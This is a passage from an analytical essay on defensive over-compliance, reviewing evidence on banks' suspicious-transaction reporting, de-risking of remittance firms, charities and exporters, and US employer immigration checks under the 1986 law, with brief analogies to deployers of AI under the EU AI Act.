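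Prosecutions for laundering are also a narrow measure of the reports' usefulness. Unger and van Waarden point out that American banks use the same form to report insider abuse, computer crime and other offences. A report that helps to convict a fraudster counts as wasted in Takáts's figures.

FinCEN's complaint is probably stronger evidence than the trend, because it describes the banks' behaviour directly. But an agency with too many reports to read has its own reasons to blame the banks that file them.

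### What Italian inspections changed

A better test compares banks that come under new pressure with similar banks that do not. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) does this with Italian records from 2012 and 2013. In that period the Bank of Italy and the Italian financial intelligence unit, the UIF, inspected 325 of the 736 banks in the sample. The paper compares the change in each inspected bank's reporting after its first inspection with the change at uninspected banks over the same months. It gives more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and past reporting. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all banks alike, such as a recession.

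An inspection led a bank to file about 18% more reports, or between three and four more a quarter. The chance that a bank filed any report in a quarter rose by about eight percentage points.

The UIF rates every report for risk from 0 to 5. Reports it rated 3 or higher rose by about 1.7 a quarter, and those it rated lower rose by about 1.6. The share of high-rated reports showed no statistically significant change. This suggests that the banks were not reporting indiscriminately, which would have produced mostly low-rated extra reports.

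The effect came from inspections that led the authorities to act. They did so after 192 of the inspections, with measures ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Inspections followed by action added about four reports a quarter, an increase of roughly 20%, whereas Gara and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of inspections without action from zero. This makes sense, since a bank that hears nothing further will assume that its reporting is good enough.

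Banks also rate their own reports, and by those ratings the quality improved after an inspection. They filed 17% more reports that they marked as high-risk and only 7% more that they marked as low-risk. The UIF's ratings show no such shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either sincerely believed they had become better at spotting risk or wanted to look as if they had. If they wanted to look better, they added some paper compliance to a real increase in useful reports.

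These results fit Takáts's model, in which pressure helps until the fine reaches the ceiling, better than the idea that any tougher enforcement produces useless reports. The median bank in the sample filed two reports a quarter, so many of these banks were probably still reporting too little. When Italian inspectors find a suspicious transaction that a bank did not report, they also ask the bank to explain, and they propose a penalty only if the explanation is inadequate. The model leaves out this step, which reduces the need to report everything for banks that have a good reason for not reporting a transaction.

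The study has several weaknesses. The authorities did not choose at random which banks to inspect, and the matching can correct only for differences the researchers could measure. A high rating from the UIF does not mean that a report led to a conviction. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, two of them in the unit whose inspections and ratings they were assessing.

Italian data from a few years earlier look worse. In 2009 Italy moved from standard reporting criteria to a "risk-based" approach, under which banks rely more on their own judgement and their knowledge of the customer. Legislators hoped for fewer, better reports. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) found that reports instead grew faster than banking activity, and that banks seemed to want less evidence before filing one. The UIF, Italy's financial intelligence unit, dismissed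 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010.

The dismissal rate then dropped to 4% in 2011, but by then the UIF was leaving about 37% of incoming reports unanalysed, and it could not dismiss a report it had not read. In 2012, with a new computer system, it cut the unanalysed share to 7.5%, and the dismissal rate stayed low at 5.4%.

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues conclude that the reform led to more false alarms and fewer misses. The dismissals support the claim about false alarms for 2009 and 2010. The fall in misses is conjecture, because the researchers had no data on misses and inferred it from their theoretical model. One of the regression results meant to place Italian banks within that model also has opposite signs in their table and their text.

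Both Italian studies can be right. In 2009 every bank became subject to a vaguer duty at once, and filing too many reports was the safe response. In 2012 and 2013 inspectors reviewed individual banks' reporting and told them what they had missed. If that explains the difference, deployers of AI, who are still waiting for guidance on Article 26, are more like the banks of 2009.

### The Netherlands before and after the big penalties

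The Netherlands moved to a risk-based approach in 2005 and for a while got the results reformers had wanted. Unger and van Waarden found that the number of reports, excluding money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be truly suspicious. Convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. From 2000 to 2007, reports from American banks and other deposit-takers almost quadrupled, from 163,000 to 649,000.

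Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to the two legal systems. The largest Dutch fine for not reporting was €150,000, and hardly anyone received one. Dutch officials had written the new reporting criteria together with the banks' trade association. An American bank faced fines in the tens of millions, which several agencies could impose, and a legal culture that rewarded caution. Unger and van Waarden doubted that the United States could simply adopt Takáts's lower fines, because severe punishment is so deeply rooted in American law.

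Part of the Dutch success has duller explanations:

- Money transfers made up 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007. With them included, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040, largely because Western Union and MoneyGram had come under the duty.
- The government had raised the amount above which banks must report certain transactions automatically, from €10,000 to €15,000. That alone would cut the number of reports, however well or badly the banks used their judgement.
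- The Dutch unit could check each report against police, tax and social security records, so it did much of the sorting itself. The price was a good deal of citizens' privacy.
- Laundering had been a separate offence in Dutch law only since 2001, and convictions were likely to climb from such a low start.

The mild Dutch regime did not last. Maastricht University's *Beyond Red Flags* lists settlements of €775 million with ING and €480 million with ABN AMRO over failures in their anti-money-laundering duties. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since observed that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks has "risen sharply", as Takáts's model predicts when penalties go up a thousandfold or more. But DNB also describes banks putting neglected customer files in order, so some of the new reports must be ones they should have filed years ago. The settlements also suggest that Dutch banks,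 whose low numbers of reports in the 2000s looked like good judgement at the time, may have missed a fair number of transactions they should have reported.

### The reforms of 2026

American officials now make much the same complaint as Takáts. On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed a "fundamental reform" of the programmes that banks must run against money laundering. Treasury officials argued that the current system too often measures success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed matching changes in July. Under its proposal, banks would concentrate on their riskier customers, and supervisors would pursue "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter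 from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither proposal had been finalised by late October 2026.

If the proposed rules take effect, a bank will have less to fear from missing a single suspicious transaction, which amounts to Takáts's first remedy. The proposal does not include his second remedy, the fee, so a false alarm would cost a bank no more than it does now. The consultancy K2 Integrity lists changes to suspicious activity reporting itself among the reforms outside this proposal.

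The Treasury is considering some of those changes separately. In September its Secretary, Scott Bessent, said it might raise the long-standing reporting thresholds and take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Higher thresholds would remove small transactions from the reports whether or not they are suspicious. The length of the relationship is a more interesting criterion because it draws on knowledge that the state lacks. Using it would make the bank a little more like Kraakman's chaperone, who judges a client from long acquaintance.

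Regulators have also tried to make it easier for banks to question customers. Revealing a report to its subject is illegal, so a nervous bank might avoid asking about a transaction at all. A joint statement of 2 September confirms that banks may discuss the underlying facts, such as where the money came from, as long as they do not disclose the report (Sanneh 2026, *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*). Unger and van Waarden give the example of a grandmother who buys her grandson a €20,000 car with cash she had kept under her pillow. A short conversation could clear up such a case. In the model, asking a question is an easy way to improve the signal, and with a better signal, a bank can face a larger fine before it starts to report everyone.

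FinCEN still imposes large penalties. In August it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act and its second against the firm. Morrison Foerster describes current enforcement as aimed at wilful misconduct, especially by repeat offenders. Such a fine should not push an honest bank into defensive filing, as long as the bank trusts regulators to tell wilful misconduct from an honest mistake.

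Computers have weakened the assumption in Takáts's model that the government treats all reports alike, so that each extra one dilutes the rest. A modern unit can search its reports with software and find patterns that no single bank could see. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of scams involving digital assets such as cryptocurrency, drawing on 33,904 reports and about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. A report that looked worthless alone may have been useful there. The new Italian computer system likewise cleared a backlog that would have taken many analysts. But Takáts warned that technology would also make reports cheaper to file. A bank whose software drafts its reports pays almost nothing for each one, so in his model a smaller fine is enough to make it report everything.

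The EU has created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which is due to supervise some of the riskiest institutions directly. Judging by the Italian results, its inspections will change banks' reporting mainly when it acts on its findings.

The US proposals have started a debate over whether supervision will become smarter or just weaker (Haque 2026, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*). The number of reports could fall in either case. To tell the two apart, FinCEN would need to rate the reports it receives, as the UIF does, and publish how the share of useful ones changes.

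## Banks that drop whole groups of customers

A bank that distrusts a customer can report the suspicious transactions and keep the account open, or it can close the account. Some banks go further and drop or refuse a whole category of customers instead of judging each one's risk, which is called de-risking. These categories include foreign banks, charities that work in war zones, and the small remittance firms that migrants use to send money home. Closing an honest charity's account this way is a false alarm that does much more harm than a needless report.

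### Why the whole group goes

Checking a customer has a large fixed cost, and some customers bring in very little money. An example with invented numbers shows how a fine can lead a bank to drop these customers.

Suppose a bank earns $2 for every $1,000 that a remittance firm sends through its account. Each year the bank has to confirm who owns the firm, test how well the firm checks its own customers, and look into unusual payments. These checks cost $6,000 whatever the firm's size, and the bank estimates the expected fine for anything it misses at $1,000. A firm that sends $5 million a year brings in $10,000, so the bank expects a profit of $3,000.

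Then a regulator imposes an enormous fine on a rival bank. Our bank doubles its spending on checks to $12,000 and raises its estimate of the expected fine to $5,000. It now loses $7,000 a year on the small firm, although it has learned nothing bad about the firm. A firm ten times the size brings in $100,000, so the bank still makes $83,000 a year on it.

The bank might prefer to keep the safe small firms and drop the rest, but identifying the safe ones requires the same $12,000 check that makes small firms unprofitable. A rule that excludes every remittance firm sending less than $8.5 million a year costs almost nothing to apply.

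The same small firm could lose its account without any change in enforcement. If competition or stricter capital requirements (rules on how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses) halved the bank's margin, the firm would bring in $5,000 but still cost the bank $7,000. A manager could truthfully call the account unprofitable whether the fine or the margin had changed, which is a large part of why researchers disagree about what causes de-risking.

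### Exporters whose banks lost their foreign partners

In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) holds deposits for another, usually in a different country, and makes international payments for it. This lets a Croatian furniture maker receive dollars from an American shop even though their banks have no accounts with each other.

The correspondent has never met the furniture maker and depends heavily on the Croatian bank's checks. This reliance began to look much more dangerous in June 2014, when American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaching sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion, and the largest earlier fine of this kind had been $1.9 billion. The US Department of Justice made clear that any transaction anywhere that threatened the integrity of the American financial system could end up in an American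 court. Although the underlying law stayed the same, many correspondents responded to this change in enforcement by cutting their networks.

Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, studied how this withdrawal affected exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They used surveys to find out when 23 local banks had lost correspondents, and linked those banks' branches to the accounts of exporting firms in the same towns from 2011 to 2020. They compared exporters in towns where at least one branch had lost a correspondent with exporters in towns where none had yet. They matched firms from the same country and industry that had similar assets, productivity and export revenue beforehand, which gave a sample of 23,751 firms.

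Two of the researchers later reported figures from a revised version in the IPP Media column *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). The revision mainly compares firms whose own bank lost a correspondent with firms whose bank did not.

| Effect of losing a correspondent | All exporters in affected towns (2023) | Clients of affected banks (2024) |
|---|---|---|
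| Chance of exporting, at first | 3.8 percentage points lower | 5.2 points lower |
| Chance of exporting, after four years | 35.2 points lower | 19.8 points lower |
| Export revenue | 53.2% lower after two years | 57% lower after four years |

The falls in revenue include those at firms that stopped exporting altogether. In the 2023 version, affected firms eventually sold more at home, but not enough to replace the lost exports, and their total revenue fell. They employed 3.3% fewer people than similar firms within a year and 11.8% fewer after four years. In the final version, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, the same four researchers, listed as Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, find that some firms closed.

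The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. A firm whose own bank lost a correspondent should suffer more than the average exporter in its town. At first it does, but after four years the estimated effect is larger for the average exporter. Different samples may explain this, but the reversal is a reason to be wary of quoting the 35-point figure alone. One of the two statistical methods in the 2023 version also found that affected firms had been doing slightly better than the others before their banks lost correspondents, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

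Firms could not simply switch banks, probably because so few banks do this work. Borchert and colleagues cite a finding that five banks hold 92% of American trade finance claims. Smaller and younger exporters suffered most, according to the 2024 column.

### What the export study can attribute to the rules

The comparison between towns shows what happens to exporters when a local bank loses a correspondent, whatever the reason. It does not use the BNP Paribas fine, so a correspondent might have left because of American enforcement, because the business made too little money, or because the local bank was badly run. Bad management would matter most, since it can harm a bank's clients in other ways, such as by reducing lending. To guard against this, the researchers adjusted for the local banks' capital, profits and lending, and found that affected and unaffected towns looked similar on many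 characteristics.

A second test does use the fine, comparing trade growth in 17 countries in emerging Europe in the year before June 2014 with the year after. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower in countries that had lost many correspondents than in countries that had lost few, and import growth fell by 24 points more. But the researchers counted correspondents lost from January 2011 to June 2016, so the test cannot separate withdrawals that followed the fine from earlier ones. They describe this test as less clean than the comparison of firms.

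The study therefore relies mostly on timing and a survey to link enforcement to withdrawal. In 2019 the researchers asked local banks in 28 countries why correspondent banks had left, and 91 answered in full. The most common main reason, at 37%, was that the business was too small to justify the cost of additional customer checks. Another 32% named stricter enforcement of rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3% named weaker demand from their own customers. These banks were explaining other banks' decisions, although many had presumably heard the reasons directly.

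The study also does not measure how much crime the withdrawals prevented. It shows that the correspondents' caution badly hurt honest exporters, but not how many launderers lost access along with them.

### Small and large banks in American counties

The harm can be much smaller when another bank is ready to take the customer. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume studied the United States after late 2012, when regulators fined the British bank HSBC $1.9 billion over money laundering and revoked First Bank of Delaware's charter for failures in its controls. Large banks responded by hiring more compliance staff. By 2013 JPMorgan had added 4,000 and HSBC 3,000.

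Small banks could not spread such costs as widely. By one industry estimate, small banks spend 0.83% of their assets on anti-laundering compliance, compared with 0.08% for large banks. A 2015 survey of community banks also found that smaller banks spent a larger share of their assets on compliance of all kinds, especially those with many deposits in areas with a heavy drug trade.

The White House drug policy office designates some counties as centres of drug trafficking, and banks there face more laundering. Ağca and colleagues compared 573 such counties with about 2,570 others from 2010 to 2016. After the tightening, small banks reduced their branches and deposits in the designated counties relative to elsewhere, while large banks expanded there. The total number of branches followed the same trend in designated and other counties.

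Large banks also lent more in the designated counties. The number of loans they made to small firms under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve poorer areas, rose by 14% relative to other counties. Total county lending to small firms showed no significant difference, so large banks seem to have filled the gap that small banks left. Mortgage lending for home purchases did not fall either, and loans for home improvements rose.

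Some local outcomes improved:

- The number of business establishments grew by about 1% more than in other counties, mostly because of small firms.
- Employment rose in shops, restaurants and hotels, although total employment and wages showed no significant change.
- Median asking prices for homes rose by about 5% more, and the increase was larger in poorer neighbourhoods.

Among small firms, however, employment and wages declined, which Ağca and colleagues think may reflect new firms starting small.

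These results are relative, so they would show no effect if stricter enforcement had reduced lending by the same proportion everywhere. County totals also cannot show whether the same people got the loans. A shopkeeper whose local banker had known her for twenty years may have lost her credit while a nearby homeowner gained some. The study measures branches, deposits and loans, so it does not show how many remittance firms or charities lost their accounts.

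It is also unclear whether the large banks were better at detecting crime. Reports of suspicious transactions rose disproportionately in the designated counties after the shift. Ağca and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot separate. The large banks may have found more laundering, filed more reports to protect themselves, or served more criminals because they expected to escape serious punishment. The US Attorney General told the Senate in 2013 that the largest banks were difficult to prosecute because of the economic consequences. If large banks expanded because they had less to fear, the tougher regime moved customers to the banks that it deterred least.

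Overseeing AI also has a fixed cost. A shop that receives forty applications a year needs a competent, trained overseer for a high-risk hiring tool, as the retail chain does, but the chain can spread the expense over 50,000 applications. The EU AI Act's lower maximum fines for smaller firms don't reduce the cost of training, so some small firms may give up such tools while large ones keep them.

### The dispute over causes

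Sources disagree about what causes de-risking partly because they define it differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and "De-Risking" Issues* (2022) describes it as an excessive industry reaction to controls on illicit payments, so the controls are the cause by definition. Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021), in *Heat versus Light*, define it as any decision to avoid a whole category of customers instead of managing its risks, and then ask what causes such decisions.

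*Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* (2015), a working group report from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, makes the best-known case against the rules. It argues that the rules created categories of customers who brought in less money than it cost to check them, and that regulators made things worse by sending banks mixed signals about how to manage the risk. Its main examples are British. In 2013 Barclays told more than 140 remittance companies that it would close their accounts. HSBC closed the accounts of several charities and other non-profits, including the Cordoba Foundation, a think tank that received government money for work against terrorism. HSBC said only that the foundation "fell outside the bank's risk appetite".

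The examples show that banks acted against whole groups, but they are weaker evidence of why, since "risk appetite" could refer to the risk of a fine, a loss of money or an embarrassing newspaper story. The working group acknowledged that its data were too weak to support judgments about the whole system. Its members served in a personal capacity, but two of them worked for the remittance companies Western Union and WorldRemit, which had an obvious interest in the question.

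The group also noted that, whatever the size of the problem, a remittance firm without a bank account may move money as bulk cash or through a less careful bank in a less transparent country. A refusal meant to keep out criminals can therefore make their payments, and everyone else's, harder for the authorities to trace.

Nance and colleagues agree that de-risking happens, but they dispute that money-laundering rules are its main cause and that it has done the widespread damage people predicted. Their paper appeared in a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, where one of them worked, but the views are their own.

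#### Payments and prices

Their strongest evidence on damage comes from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. The number of active correspondents fell by 22% between 2011 and 2019, but payment messages rose by about 45% in number and about 22% in value. The cost of sending $200 home fell from roughly 9.5% of the amount in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017, and remittances kept growing.

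This rules out a general collapse but shows little about who lost access, because a global total can rise while small exporters in Croatia lose half their foreign sales. The value of payments fell in 78 of the 228 jurisdictions, including a drop of about 30% in Caribbean financial centres such as the Bahamas and Barbados. Nance and colleagues acknowledge that remittances might have grown faster with more correspondent banks.

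#### Timing and the size of fines

Nance and colleagues also argue that correspondents were already leaving in 2011, before the largest fines. Borchert and colleagues, using data from the same network, describe the number of correspondents as stable until 2013, and their chart of market concentration shows little change until 2014. An early start would fit the International Monetary Fund's account, which traces the withdrawals to the financial crisis of 2007–08. After the crisis, banks concentrated on their main markets, and new capital and liquidity requirements made correspondent banking less attractive. A later acceleration would fit the view that enforcement drove the withdrawals, which could have started early and still sped up later.

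HSBC's $1.9 billion fine was 8.7% of its pre-tax profit for the previous year, by Ağca and colleagues' figures. Nance and colleagues point out that it was only 0.07% of the bank's total holdings, and that the bank had knowingly understaffed its compliance department and let suspicious transactions go unreviewed. But holdings are a poor measure of how much a fine deters. A bank deciding whether to serve remittance firms will compare a possible fine with what it earns from them, which is far less than its total profit.

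They make a better point about sanctions. The International Monetary Fund calculated that breaches of the laundering and terrorist-financing rules accounted for only 16% of what banks had paid for misconduct, and most of the large American penalties in this area, including BNP Paribas's, concerned sanctions. A government that relaxed its laundering rules but not its sanctions might therefore save few accounts. The distinction hardly matters to the remittance firm, because the bank can avoid both kinds of penalty by closing the account.

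#### What banks and charities said

In a 2015 World Bank survey about why correspondent banks were withdrawing, 95% of large international banks cited concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing, compared with 48% of banking authorities and 19% of local and regional banks. The authorities most often cited low profit (64%) and changes in risk appetite (55%).

Nance and colleagues treat this as evidence against the simple story. The large banks did have a reason to blame their regulators, but they also knew their own motives best. "Low profit" is not really a rival explanation, because the cost of checking reduces the profit. The most common reply in the 2019 survey by Borchert and colleagues combined the two explanations.

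The evidence from charities is mixed too. In a 2016 survey of American non-profits that work abroad, two-thirds reported trouble with banking, but only 15% had it regularly, and 69% thought the problem was staying about the same. They named Europe most often as the destination of delayed transfers, ahead of the Middle East and other regions that one might expect banks to avoid. Nance and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a crackdown on terrorist financing. It may only mean that these charities make more transfers to Europe, which a count of delays alone can't rule out.

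For charities, one piece of evidence bears directly on the rules. In 2001 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, called non-profits "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, with little evidence. It withdrew that wording in 2016. Two years later, compliance staff from a large international bank complained that American examiners still asked for a list of its non-profit customers. A bank asked for such a list will reasonably conclude that serving fewer non-profits would be safer.

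#### Where the evidence points

Enforcement is probably one of several causes of de-risking, and it does most harm to customers who were already barely profitable. According to Ağca and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that many banks named the fines and tougher enforcement as reasons for scaling back near the Mexican border. The other causes are thin margins, capital rules, competition from new payment companies and worries about reputation.

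These causes can also combine, and then removing one may not be enough. Suppose the small remittance firm's bank faced both the higher costs and the halved margin from the earlier example. Ending the stricter enforcement would cut the cost of the account from $17,000 to $7,000, but the firm would still bring in only $5,000. Although enforcement would have made the account far more expensive, as critics of the rules say, Nance and colleagues would be right that reforming the rules would not bring it back.

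Reducing the fixed cost is a more promising remedy, and people on both sides of the dispute favour some version of it. The working group recommended standard identifiers for companies and shared verification, and Nance and colleagues mention proposals for a common checking service for non-profits. If four banks that dealt with the same remittance firm split one $12,000 check, each would pay $3,000. An account that brought in $10,000 would then make money again, even with the higher expected fine of $5,000. But a bank that relies on a shared check will still worry that the regulator will fine it for the check's mistakes, so it may repeat the work itself.

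### Debanking in 2025 and 2026

American politicians have since taken up account closures, which they call "debanking", but their main complaint is a different one, that banks refuse customers because of the customers' politics or line of business. An executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directed federal regulators to remove reputation risk (the danger that an association with a customer will damage the bank's name) from their guidance and examination manuals.

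In the latest official findings, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported that the nine largest US banks had denied services over reputation risk, according to Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026). The OCC found numerous instances in which such policies had "disadvantaged" customers for their ideological views, according to Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk*.

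The report is official, but it comes from an administration that had already taken a side, and the experts in Compliance Week saw political motives in it. They also regarded reputation risk as a real business concern. The finding that nine banks had such policies does not show how many accounts they closed, or how many of those closures had another sufficient reason. It is also of little relevance to remittance firms and foreign banks, whose trouble with banks comes mostly from the cost of checking them.

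The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to crack down on discriminatory debanking, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* doubts that this fits within the bureau's authority and its promise to avoid "novel legal theories". In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look, according to Sanneh (2026), *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The agencies contrasted this with a focus on what Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* calls "process and documentation concerns". These standards are not a debanking rule, but small accounts become cheaper to keep if examiners demand less paperwork about customers.

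Penalties for refusal would change a bank's incentives more directly. In the first section's example, the firm whose check caught only half of the harmful cases lost $350 on each case it accepted and nothing on each case it refused. A penalty of more than $350 for each unjustified refusal would make checking the better choice. The firm would still lose money, so it might look for less obvious ways to get rid of the customer. Some charities in the 2016 survey already described such treatment, with 33% reporting higher fees and 26% reporting unusual or repeated requests for information.

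Under Britain's Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025, a bank closing an account must normally give the customer 90 days' notice and a specific explanation if the contract was made on or after 28 April 2026. There are exceptions, including for some cases of suspected crime. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive has since 2018 entitled payment companies, including remittance firms, to bank accounts on objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate terms. A bank that refuses a company an account must give its reasons to the national regulator. A regulator that collected those reasons could see whether a bank had examined each firm or had given the same explanation for all of them.

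## Employers and landlords who must check immigration status

A restaurant owner hiring a dishwasher knows far less about the applicant than a bank knows about its customers, and usually has only a few minutes and a couple of identity cards to judge by. In 1986 the United States made all employers responsible for keeping out workers who had no legal right to a job. In 2014 Britain gave landlords a similar duty to screen tenants. A miss occurs when someone without legal status gets the job or flat, and a false alarm occurs when someone with a right to it is turned away.

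### The American law of 1986

The Immigration Reform and Control Act followed 15 years of debate. Congress wanted to remove the jobs that drew people across the border, so the Act introduced the first federal penalties for employers who knowingly hired people without permission to work in the country.

The employer must also complete Form I-9 for each new employee, including citizens. In the law's early years, an employee could prove the right to work with any of 17 documents, including a US passport, a Social Security card and a Native American tribal document. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which enforced the law, issued ten of the 17. The employer certifies on the form that the documents appear genuine and relate to the person who presented them. An employer who knowingly hires an unauthorised worker can face criminal penalties and fines, which rise for repeat offenders.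 Failing to complete the forms is a separate violation.

Congress foresaw that nervous employers might avoid anyone who looked or sounded foreign, so it banned employers with four or more employees from discriminating by national origin or citizenship status when they hire or fire. It also created an Office of Special Counsel in the Justice Department to prosecute complaints. A judge can order the employer to hire the person with back pay and to pay a fine. An American bank faces almost no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, but an American employer can, at least in principle, be penalized both for hiring an unauthorized worker and for wrongly rejecting an authorized one.

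Congress also ordered its audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to report on the law three times. If GAO found a widespread pattern of discrimination resulting solely from the penalties, Congress could use a fast procedure to repeal them. The third report, *Immigration Reform* (1990), found such a pattern.

### What employers admitted

GAO mailed a questionnaire to 9,491 employers in 1989. About a third had closed, could not be found, had no employees or did their hiring elsewhere. Of the remaining 6,317, 69% sent usable replies, which GAO generalized to 4.6 million employers nationwide. The replies were anonymous. GAO avoided the word "discrimination" in the questionnaire and asked whether the firm had begun certain practices because of its understanding of the 1986 law.

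| Practice begun because of the law | Estimated employers | Share of all employers |
|---|---|---|
| Any national-origin discrimination | 461,000 | 10% |
| – refusing people because of foreign appearance or accent | 227,000 | 5% |
| – applying the checks only to people who looked or sounded foreign | 346,000 | 8% |
| Citizenship discrimination only | 430,000 | 9% |
| Either kind | 891,000 | 19% |

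Some employers did both things listed in the indented rows. Citizenship discrimination here means hiring only people born in the United States, or refusing people with temporary work papers. An estimated 56,000 employers turned down people who showed Puerto Rican birth certificates, although Puerto Ricans are American citizens.

The 346,000 employers who checked selectively are the clearest evidence that the law changed behaviour, because the checks did not exist before it. They are weaker evidence of lost jobs, since a foreign-looking applicant who produced the right papers might still be hired. GAO was concerned about authorised workers who did not have their papers to hand and lost the job to someone the employer never asked for papers. These employers also did less checking than the law required, because they skipped everyone who looked and sounded American.

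The 227,000 employers who refused people outright are the closest match to defensive over-restriction, but that figure depends on employers' accounts of their own motives. An employer who had always avoided Hispanic applicants could now blame the law, and one who wanted Congress to repeal the penalties had a reason to exaggerate. Others presumably hid what they did. GAO tested the questionnaire more than 60 times beforehand and saw no sign that employers were using the law to excuse discrimination they already practiced. It also counted employers who skipped a question about discrimination as not discriminating. The true number could be higher or lower, and the survey could not show how many people lost jobs.

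### The paired audit

GAO also tested how employers treated applicants. With the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, it recruited 16 male college students aged 19 to 24 and paired each Hispanic student, who had a foreign appearance and accent, with a student it called an Anglo, who had neither. The two members of each pair were closely matched in education, work experience and ability to express themselves. Both said they were citizens and, if asked, offered the same kinds of document, a driver's licence and a Social Security card. They applied for low-skilled jobs advertised in newspapers by 360 employers in Chicago and San Diego, and each member applied first half the time.

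The Anglo testers received 52% more job offers than the Hispanic testers (129 against 85) and a third more interviews. In one case, a Hispanic tester telephoned about a shipping job, and the man who answered said it was filled. Fifteen minutes later the same man invited the Anglo tester to an interview, and afterwards offered him the job.

The Hispanic tester fared worse at 31% of the employers and the Anglo tester at 11%. Some differences within a pair were bound to arise by chance, for instance because an employer was in a bad mood. If chance explains all of the 11%, it should explain about as much of the 31%, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 14 to 26 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

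This is strong evidence of discrimination in the two cities, but it doesn't show that the law caused the discrimination. An employer who disliked Hispanic people and an employer who feared a fine would both have hired the Anglo tester. To tell these motives apart, GAO would have needed the same audit from before 1986 or from a city where the law did not apply, and neither existed. GAO tried instead to learn the cause by sending its questionnaire to the 360 employers after the audit, but too few replied, and the person who filled in the form might not have been the one who had met the testers.

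GAO acknowledged throughout the study that it had no sensitive measure of discrimination from before the law and no comparison group of exempt employers. Two of its cruder measures did cover the earlier years: the rate at which Hispanic and other minority jobseekers found work through state employment services in Florida, Illinois and Texas, and the number of national-origin complaints to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Neither showed a change after 1986. GAO argued that these measures could miss discrimination because employers who recruit through state services expect minority applicants and may discriminate less than others, and because people rarely know why they did not get a job. Both points are reasonable, but the study's only before-and-after comparisons still do not support its conclusion.

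GAO ultimately concluded that the law probably caused a substantial amount of the discrimination. That conclusion seems safe for the selective checks and likely, though less certain, for the refusals.

These GAO figures cover discrimination in hiring and firing but not in pay. An employer who doubted a worker's papers could hire him anyway and pay him less to make up for the risk of a fine. This could affect more people than refusals to hire. Employers of seasonal farm workers were exempt from the penalties until December 1988. If, before that date, Hispanic workers' pay fell relative to other workers' pay in construction but not on farms, the penalties would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the same law gave many unauthorised workers legal status, which could also change wages.

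### Complete forms and forged cards

GAO also found that the law had apparently reduced illegal immigration. A statistical study by the Urban Institute suggested the same, as did two surveys in Mexico, where people believed that American jobs had become harder to find. About 16% of the unauthorised workers whom the INS caught at workplaces in August and September 1989 reported trouble finding a job because of the checks. That figure excludes people who had given up and gone home.

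Any reduction did not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification* (2016) reports that the unauthorised population fell to an estimated 1.9 million in 1988, as people gained legal status under the law, but had grown past its earlier level by the early 1990s. It concludes that realistic forged documents had effectively undermined the form.

The forgeries worked because the law punishes only employers who knowingly employ unauthorised workers. One employer told GAO that a set of false papers, with a Social Security card, a work card and an Arizona driver's licence, sold for $300 to $500. The worker shows the cards, and the employer copies the details onto the form and signs that the cards appear genuine. The INS generally could not penalise that employer. An honest employer who could not recognise a forgery and a dishonest one who did not care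 would have identical files. These files protect the employer much as the $5 file in the first section did, which was a complete defence against a fine, but here the worker pays most of the cost.

In August and September 1989, INS agents examined the documents of unauthorised workers they had caught. They judged 106 of 110 alien registration cards and 71% of the Social Security cards to be counterfeit. This shows how people got past employers' checks, but not what share of all new employees used forged papers.

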